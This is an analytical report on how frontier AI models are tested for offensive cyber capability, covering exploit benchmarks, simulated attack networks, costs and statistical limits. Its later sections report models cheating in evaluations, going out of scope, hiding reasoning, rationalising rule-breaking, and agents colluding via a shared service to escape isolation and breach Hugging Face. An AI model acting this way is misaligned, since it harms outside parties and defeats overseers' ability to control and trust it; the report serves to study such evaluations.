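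With two hours per task and the standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. These totals include only attempts that exploited the assigned flaw, but the models often found and used an easier one nearby. If those attempts also count, Mythos Preview retrieved 226 strings and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, which shrinks Mythos Preview's lead from 31% to 8%. The stricter count is better for comparing how well models exploit a particular flaw. The looser count is closer to what matters to an attacker who just wants to get in, and it also reflects some ability to find flaws.

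An AI judge decided which flaw each successful attempt had used. Wang and colleagues tested two judges against human experts on 58 attempts. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and the one based on Claude agreed on 56. In the other two, the Claude judge counted the attempt as using the assigned flaw when it had used a different one. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's attempts, so the figure of 157 may be too high, though probably by just a few tasks.

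The defences made a much larger difference. When the researchers switched them back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The totals without defences therefore overstate how many of these flaws a model could exploit on a well-configured machine, although 45 is still worrying.

ExploitBench covers only one program, but it records how far a model got. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, took 41 known flaws in V8 and left its defences on, including an internal sandbox that confines the damage from a flaw. The model receives the fix along with a short description, which tells it roughly where the flaw is. It then has three attempts, each of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 abilities on five tiers. (They number the tiers from 5 at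 the bottom to 1 at the top, the reverse of Anthropic's ladder.)

Software grades the exploits without a judge. To check whether an exploit can read forbidden memory, for example, the software hides a random value there and compares it with the value the exploit returns. It repeats the check three times with the memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on one fixed address fails. These checks make the benchmark hard to cheat, but an unreliable exploit can fail them even if a patient attacker could still use it.

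For three of the models, the number of flaws on which they reached each stage was as follows:

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 triggered nearly three-quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview but completed only one exploit, and only when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool. The other models failed at the sandbox. Mythos Preview finished the exploit in 18 of the 21 cases where it got past the sandbox. Some of the other models' failed attempts ended with plenty of turns left, so more turns alone would probably not have let them match Mythos Preview.

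Reminders during the task made surprisingly little difference to Mythos Preview. In a second version of the test, the software reminded models to submit their work and not to stop early. Mythos Preview completed 16 exploits in that version, compared with 18 in the first. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model exploited 21 different flaws across the two versions, which is the most widely circulated figure. That total comes from six attempts at each flaw, so it is not comparable to another model's result from three attempts.

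### The latest scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives newer results for ExploitBench and ExploitGym, including some for two models released in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | – | 70% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – |
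| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |

Fable 5.1's ExploitGym score comes from Mythos, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The best score on ExploitBench had been far lower four months earlier. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview's average in May was 9.9 of the 16 abilities, or 62%, with reminders.

Astra's 100% is a score for exploiting known flaws. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the score combines the abilities a model demonstrated over five attempts at each flaw, and that the model had the fixes and debugging tools. The score therefore doesn't measure how often Astra would find a flaw in an up-to-date browser by itself.

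Astra's score is 61 points lower on the newer flaws, which it can't have seen in training, but memorisation can't account for the whole gap. The newer test counts only exploits that run code of the model's choice, in V8 and in official releases of Chrome, and gives no partial credit. OpenAI also warns that some of its 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test conditions, so the highest achievable score may be below 100%.

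Sol's 5.5% is misleading for a different reason. Sol often hit the 300-turn limit, which a real customer wouldn't face, and it scored 11.5% in runs where it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times the first figure and between three and four times the second. Even the smaller gain is a large improvement for one generation.

ExploitGym scores depend on the time limit too. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, whereas Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after two hours. A short limit therefore understates the best models' abilities the most. OpenAI removed the limit for Astra and Sol, though it says they work fast enough that this had little effect. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13% of the tasks in the original paper but 26% in OpenAI's June figures, so results from different reports shouldn't be ranked together.

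CyberGym no longer separates the leading models well. Machine Heart's *How GPT-5.5-Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports June scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model at the time, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The two OpenAI models are less than 4 points apart on CyberGym but more than 13 apart on ExploitGym, where the specialised model scored 39.5%. Such models now routinely reproduce a flaw from a description, but they still often fail to exploit it.

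OpenAI has emphasised a new security model's discoveries in real software. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, reports that OpenAI used the model, which he calls ChatGPT Cyber, to find 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel and 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. The two numbers shouldn't be added, since a potential issue may turn out to be a false alarm or a harmless mistake. Neither count measures how many of the findings an attacker could use. The network results that Help Net Security reported for GPT-6.2 Astra also can't be compared with the scores above.

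### What a finding costs

The most serious flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost under $20,000.

The $50 figure is accurate but almost useless for estimating what such a flaw costs to find because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Suppose each run cost $20 and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw. The chance of finding it at least once in *n* runs is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

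| Budget | Runs | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $40 | 2 | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| $20,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| $60,000 | 3,000 | 95% |

A single success is weak evidence that the chance of success is one in a thousand, and the runs were not really interchangeable, because each concentrated on a different file. Someone who already knew the right file could have found the flaw for much less money, but the other runs were needed to identify that file.

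Attributing the whole bill to that single flaw would instead overstate its cost, because the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost was about $500 each. That is a reasonable average for OpenBSD, but the other findings were less serious. The figure also covers only finding the flaws, and it excludes the cost of the people who built the set-up and checked the reports.

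Counting only successful attempts also understates the cost of producing an exploit. In ExploitGym, with the defences off, GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost about $23 each. But it spent an average of $34.55 on each of 898 tasks and succeeded on 120, so the total cost per success was about $259, eleven times as much. In ExploitBench, with V8's defences on, Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 on average. It made three attempts at each of 41 flaws and exploited 18 of them, so the total cost per exploited flaw was roughly $1,400. On one of the easier flaws, though, a typical success cost $43.

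Even $1,400 is cheap if the alternative is paying an expert for weeks of work. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Nobody timed the testers on the same flaws, however, so the saving remains uncertain.

One outsider's spending gives a rough check on the laboratories' cost figures. Max Justicz, a start-up's chief technology officer who looks for security flaws as a hobby, told Fernholz that he had spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits. One came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which he could use through OpenAI's programme for defenders. He pointed it at code in which he had found a flaw years before and asked it to find others at least as serious. Within two hours, it found a severe vulnerability that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used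 version of Linux. Telling the model where to look probably saved him a good deal of money.

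## Testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack

After taking control of the furniture maker's web server, the intruder still has most of the steps to the payroll files left to complete. To test whether a model can complete them, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network of machines, accounts and services. The model can attack the range without harming a real company, as long as it stays within the permitted scope. In one AISI exercise, agents went outside that scope.

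In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI moved from public capture-the-flag tasks to its own ranges because the tasks were unrealistic and too simple, and barely represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. He described ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. The first ranges that AISI announced as fully solved had realistic layouts but no defensive tools.

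### How a range works

The best-known example is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally copy data from a protected internal database. AISI planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them into a chain of 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

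AISI assumes that someone has already given the attacker access to the network, so a perfect score on The Last Ones doesn't show whether a model could get past the furniture maker's upload program or whatever else stands between the company and the internet.

In the set-up described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model works in a simple loop of reasoning about what to do, running a command and reading the result. It has some extra tools as well as those in Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can consider at once, so the scaffold periodically condenses the record of earlier work.

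Evaluators group the 32 steps into nine milestones and count how many steps the model completes. A run counts as a full solution only if the model reaches the end, which is demanding because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If a model has the same chance *q* of eventually getting past each step, its chance of finishing is *q*³². Raising *q* from 96.3% to 98.4% therefore doubles the chance of finishing, from 30% to 60%. Real steps are not equally hard, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but this calculation helps explain why completion rates can rise suddenly while the underlying skills improve gradually.

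When a model gets stuck, evaluators can't always tell why. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could mean the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. Human supervision would probably fix only the second problem.

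A model may also stop partway through an attack only because it has used up its token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. In a summary of separate work on computing budgets, AISI reports that raising the limits changes both models' measured ability and how fast the best ones appear to improve.

The missing defences probably matter more than any of this. The Last Ones has no security staff watching the network and no defensive software. Models aren't penalised for setting off alarms, so one that completes all 32 steps noisily gets the same score as one that nobody would have noticed. If a security team had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of spotting and ejecting the intruder at each step, only 0.95³², or about 19%, of otherwise perfect attacks would reach the database.

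### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. The test couldn't show whether the model could defeat a well-defended network, and AISI did not claim that it could.

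AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a factory or power plant. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, which left its later skills untested.

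A few weeks later AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved during development) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The product's name hadn't changed, so anyone relying on the April result would have had no obvious reason to think it was out of date.

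Published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones differ. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* both report AISI's original result as 2 of 10 runs. In its later post with the new Mythos Preview results, AISI gives 3 of 10 and doesn't explain the change. AISI may have run ten new attempts or reclassified one of the old ones. That post mentions a newer checkpoint, but only for Mythos Preview. A difference of one run in ten is far too small to support any conclusion about the model.

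### What ten runs can show

A model whose true success rate is 20%, or 50%, could easily succeed in three runs out of ten. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the evaluators' results. The model would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time if its true rate were at the lower end of the interval, and this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

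| Range and model | Completed runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| The Last Ones: Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones: Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones: GPT-5.5, first figure | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| The Last Ones: GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower: Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
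| Zero Energy: GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy: GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

These intervals are wide enough to weaken some conclusions readers might draw from the results. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones twice as often as the older one, but the counts alone are weak evidence that it was better. If the two were equally good and had nine successes in twenty runs between them, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower, which only the newer checkpoint completed, somewhat strengthens the evidence for a real improvement. But even a model that failed all ten runs could have a true success rate as high as 31%.

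The results also can't be used to rank Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5 on completed attacks. They do support the weaker claim that both models can sometimes finish the whole chain, which matters more for policy. One genuine success is enough to establish that a model can do this, even if its other runs fail.

The width of the interval matters a great deal when an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true success rate is 7%, the chance of at least one success in five independent tries is about 30%, while at 65% it is over 99%. On a real network the tries wouldn't be independent, since a failed one might alert the defenders.

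More runs would make it easier to tell models apart. Evaluators would need roughly 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 42 runs would cost about $3,600. The best models may cost more, and each run also takes time and a fresh copy of the network. Still, the cost is small for a government institute when the result could influence a release decision.

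The average number of steps completed gets more information from each run, because a run that fails at step 25 scores higher than one that fails at step 5. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but each average comes from only ten runs. Some of AISI's older comparisons use fewer. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so their results are least certain at the large token budgets that matter most for long attacks. Steps also aren't equally harmful, and a model that completes 31 of them without reaching the database hasn't stolen any of its data.

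The intervals in the table also don't cover uncertainty about how a model would do on other networks. Ten runs on The Last Ones help to estimate how often the model would beat that network again, but they provide little evidence of how it would do elsewhere. Evaluators need more ranges to estimate its performance on networks with different software and security flaws.

### Zero Energy

Both early ranges had a deliberately built route to the goal. A model that solved them showed it could follow such a route, and it may have been helped by every flaw having been put there on purpose. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range with no planted route.

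AISI spent five months building the test with SpecterOps, an American security company. It simulates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered Windows domains, for corporate, management and research use. Its protections include a single login system, a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection software on the machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the review found no complete route to the objective.

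The model started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login details for the firm's systems. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain, and gave it no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can sometimes use it in place of the password. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* describes the criterion for success as submitting the correct hash, so a model could not pass just by claiming to have succeeded.

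Leaving out a planted route makes success more impressive but failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether they were too weak or whether the network had no way through. The results resolved this:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | none |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
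| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. None of its runs failed, so there are no unsuccessful attempts to add to the cost, and $168 is a fair estimate of what a success costs in tokens on this network. Many headlines gave a lower figure. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports the fastest of the twelve runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long. The difference would matter to a defender, because a five-hour attack can fit into one night, whereas a 15-hour attack probably runs into somebody's working day.

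The comparison with Sol is the strongest result in the series. If Sol had made only three attempts and were as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, there would be a 1 in 455 chance that all three failures in the fifteen runs were Sol's. Sol was still a capable model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it came close to completing all of The Last Ones on average. Zero Energy, the harder range, separated two models that might have scored similarly on The Last Ones.

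Both Astra models succeeded every time, so the results don't show whether one is more reliable. Their median times differ by a factor of 2.8, which suggests that the newer one is faster. Between 10 and 13 November, AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from shortly before its release, according to Diario TI.

AISI also reports that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. The behaviour is relevant to the second way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level, which is by carrying out new strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI had based GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating mostly on browser and kernel exploits, and Zero Energy adds evidence from a network attack that OpenAI did not run itself.

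### How hard was the hardened network?

The most serious flaw in the test was an error in the range's router. It let a model disguise its traffic as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although the model still had no login details. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise".

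Because of this error, Zero Energy shows little about whether models can get into a hardened network from outside. Its result about what they can do inside largely stands, since they still had to get from no credentials to the administrator's hash. Specialists spent five months on this network and reviewed its security, but missed a mistake that let an intruder in. Real companies make such mistakes too, usually with less review, so the error is a weak reason to dismiss the test. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

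Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well with the software that simulated the machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an isolated part of memory. This is relevant because the goal of the test was to obtain a login secret, although nobody has shown that the protections would have stopped the attack. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. They ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was monitoring or responding to alerts.

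Some of the simplifications may have made the test harder, or at least different. The network was small, had no real users to trick or imitate, and had none of the forgotten old systems found in most companies. It also ran entirely on the firm's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. A typical company would have more protection of some kinds, but also more mistakes for an attacker to exploit.

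In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, and the NCSC told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Both points seem right. What AISI left out is some reassurance for a company with an attentive security team, but very little for one that has no such team and a network less carefully built than Zero Energy.

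The result is consistent with Irregular's finding of no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, because Zero Energy did not have the best protection available. Credential Guard was off, and nobody was responding to alerts.

Evidence from real systems is scarcer. In July 2026 AISI described how its engineers had used several frontier models to search for weaknesses in the institute's own cloud research platform. One model found a chain of five techniques that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. That search cost under £150 in tokens, and the whole project under £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted the route or simplified the platform for a test. As in the ranges, though, the owners wanted the model to succeed and weren't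 trying to stop it.

### A set of ranges that outsiders can run

AISI's ranges are private, which keeps the solutions out of training data but also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests or looking for errors like the one in the router. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai instead published a set of ranges, along with the software for running them and checking the results.

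The researchers divided the attack into two parts. In the first, the model faces one of 15 real web applications, which together contain 110 vulnerabilities, and has to find and exploit as many as it can. Some of the vulnerabilities are undisclosed, some are public, and the researchers added others. In the second, the model starts at an entry point to one of eight simulated company networks, which have 156 internal machines in total, and has to spread from there. AISI's early ranges started after initial access, so they left out the part of the attack that the web applications cover.

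Some of the networks also have defences that The Last Ones lacked, including antivirus software, decoy machines for detecting intruders, and a simulated operator who reacts to suspicious activity.

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold with the same instructions and limits on the number of steps. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool did best in both parts. It did better when the researchers gave it more concrete hints:

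| | No hints | More concrete hints |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exploiting web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

For web applications, the hints could include which pages were vulnerable and to what kind of attack. For networks, they could include the layout and the known flaws on particular machines. Success on web applications doubled with hints, which suggests that finding the vulnerable page was a large part of the difficulty. But even with hints, the model failed to solve two-thirds of the tasks.

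The Fudan figure of 31.7% is a share of separate tasks, so it can't be compared with GPT-5.5's two or three complete runs out of ten on The Last Ones, where AISI counted whole attacks. The open ranges are more useful for what they show about defences. The models altered their malicious code to get past protection software on some machines, but they also fell for decoys and left warning signs that a defender could have used. Their performance varied from run to run, and they often failed to complete long attack chains. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems they tested could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

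That conclusion may be out of date, because GPT-5.5 is at least two generations older than GPT-6.2 Astra and the Fudan results don't show how the newer model would cope with decoys. GPT-6 Astra barely improved on Sol in Irregular's evasion tests, which is a reason not to assume that GPT-6.2 Astra would do well. A natural next experiment would be to run the Astra models on the open networks with the defences on. It would have to happen fairly soon, because models trained after the ranges became public may have been trained on them.

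### Measuring the pace with time horizons

Because each range is a single network, a handful of them can't give a smooth measure of progress. To track how fast models are improving, AISI uses its larger collection of shorter tasks and converts the results into a "time horizon". This is the time a human expert needs to complete tasks on which a model has a given success rate. AISI usually reports the horizon for 80% success.

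AISI gives each task a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then runs each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and uses the results to estimate how the model's success rate changes with task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, which means AISI estimates that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the collection. The 16 minutes refers to the expert's time, not the model's, and the model can't necessarily do everything an expert can do in that time.

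AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

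Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI does not know whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its data can't easily settle the question because the February curve was fitted to only a few models. No single model determined the result, since leaving out any one of them kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But a curve through so few points is still a poor guide to the next one, and because it only describes past results, a new model can land far above it.

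The test also had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the limit. Because the models hardly ever failed, the test can't show how long a task would have to be before they started failing. AISI can therefore be confident that both models beat the trend, but not about how far.

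The token limit, by contrast, understates what models can do, especially the newest ones, which gain the most from larger budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 29 times as many tokens as the limit allows. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without it, success rates on the short tasks are also too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Data from METR, a research non-profit, give some outside support for the general pace. METR measures time horizons for software engineering, which shares many skills with hacking. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This agreement makes it less likely that AISI's estimate is just a result of the particular hacking tasks it chose. It is weaker support for AISI's figures on how long the tasks take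 humans, since experts can easily differ in speed and AISI had only a few timings for its longest tasks.

Later in the year, AISI's forecasts also underestimated progress, as its curve had. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and CursDeGuvernare reports that progress exceeded AISI's expectations even though AISI kept raising them. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after the first model completed The Last Ones.

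## Misleading results and accidents during testing

AISI published the router error along with its Zero Energy results, so readers can allow for it. Other errors in cyber tests are harder to notice, and they can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Evaluators mostly have to find them by reading transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a run.

| Error | Effect on score | How it shows | What catches it |
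|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy tools or instructions | Too low | Runs fail on typing errors or crashed tools | Improve the scaffold on practice tasks, then test again |
| Small budget | Too low | Runs hit the limit while still making progress | Raise the limit until the score stops rising |
| Refusals | Too low | The model declines and stops | Count refusals separately and test a version that doesn't refuse |
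| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | The model fails tasks easier than ones it passes | Change the model's reasons to fail, or train it on similar tasks |
| Broken tasks | Too low | No model ever solves the task | Complete the intended route before the test |
| Leaked answers | Too high | The score drops on newer tasks | Use unpublished tasks |
| Shortcuts | Too high | The model has the answer without doing the work | Read transcripts and network logs |
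| Easy starting position | Too high | Successful runs skip part of the attack | Test from several positions and report each one |

Refusals can lower a model's score even after the developer turns off its classifiers, the separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, because the model itself may still have learned to refuse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training. Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions that lack this training. Running both versions on the same tasks would show how much refusals lower the score.

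Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is very hard to rule out, because a model that fails on purpose gets the same score as one that can't do the task. In the incidents described below, models went to extreme lengths to get a high score. This is only weak evidence that sandbagging is not the main problem in current cyber tests, because a model that held back skilfully wouldn't cause an incident.

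Broken tasks can cause accidents as well as low scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models before July 2026. Even experts can't always tell whether a flaw is exploitable, so some of these tasks may be impossible. If all 198 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 78%, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% would mean it had solved about 54% of the solvable tasks.

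### How often models cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) measured how often models tried to cheat in capture-the-flag cyber tests without being prompted to. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was out of scope or explicitly against the rules, and the model took it to reach its goal in a way the task shouldn't permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

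All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, including 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) for GPT-5.4. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that every model had 475 runs. The intervals below are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
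|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11–17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6–11% |

The models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for answers. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods mattered a great deal.

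An AI monitor reviewed each run's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how much it missed by checking it against cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds. For its published capability results, AISI also reviews transcripts manually, and it says that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated undetected in those results. That is reassuring about crude cheating, but AISI can't count cases its reviewers missed.

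Asking models afterwards is an unreliable way to find out whether they cheated. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said that the rules had allowed it. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

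In the most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to complete. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside internet service, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

### Scoring a cheated run

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It solves 40 as intended, gets the flag by cheating in 10 and fails the other 50. Its score depends on what the evaluators do with the cheated runs:

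| Treatment of the 10 cheated runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as successes | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 40 ÷ 90 | 44% |
| Count them as failures | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |

A rival model that solved 45 of its 100 tasks without cheating would look worse than this model if evaluators counted cheated runs as successes, but better if they used either of the other methods. Counting cheated runs as failures is the safest choice when evaluators want to claim that the model can do the task. But it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. The best solution is to remove the shortcut and repeat the ten runs. If four then succeeded, the model's score would be 44%.

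AISI's 14.1% can't simply be subtracted from GPT-5.4's score because it includes failed attempts to cheat. Still, AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cheating on a test can also be evidence that a model is dangerous. A model that breaks into the evaluator's servers to find the answer has failed the assigned task, but it may have shown more hacking skill than the task required.

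### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during the ExploitGym test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

The agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had no direct internet access, and they weren't supposed to communicate. But they shared an internal service for installing software, and that service had flaws nobody knew about. They used it to leave each other messages and eventually to get online.

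*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

In its first statement about the breach, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been after test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the assigned flaw. They attacked a real company to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make. Without the check, the scorer would also have accepted a flag that an agent had got by cheating,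 so results from this version need a separate review of the transcripts.

Impossible or very hard tasks played a large part in leading agents to look for workarounds. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion. Evaluators raise budgets to avoid underestimating a model, but this also gives a stuck model more time to look for ways around the task.

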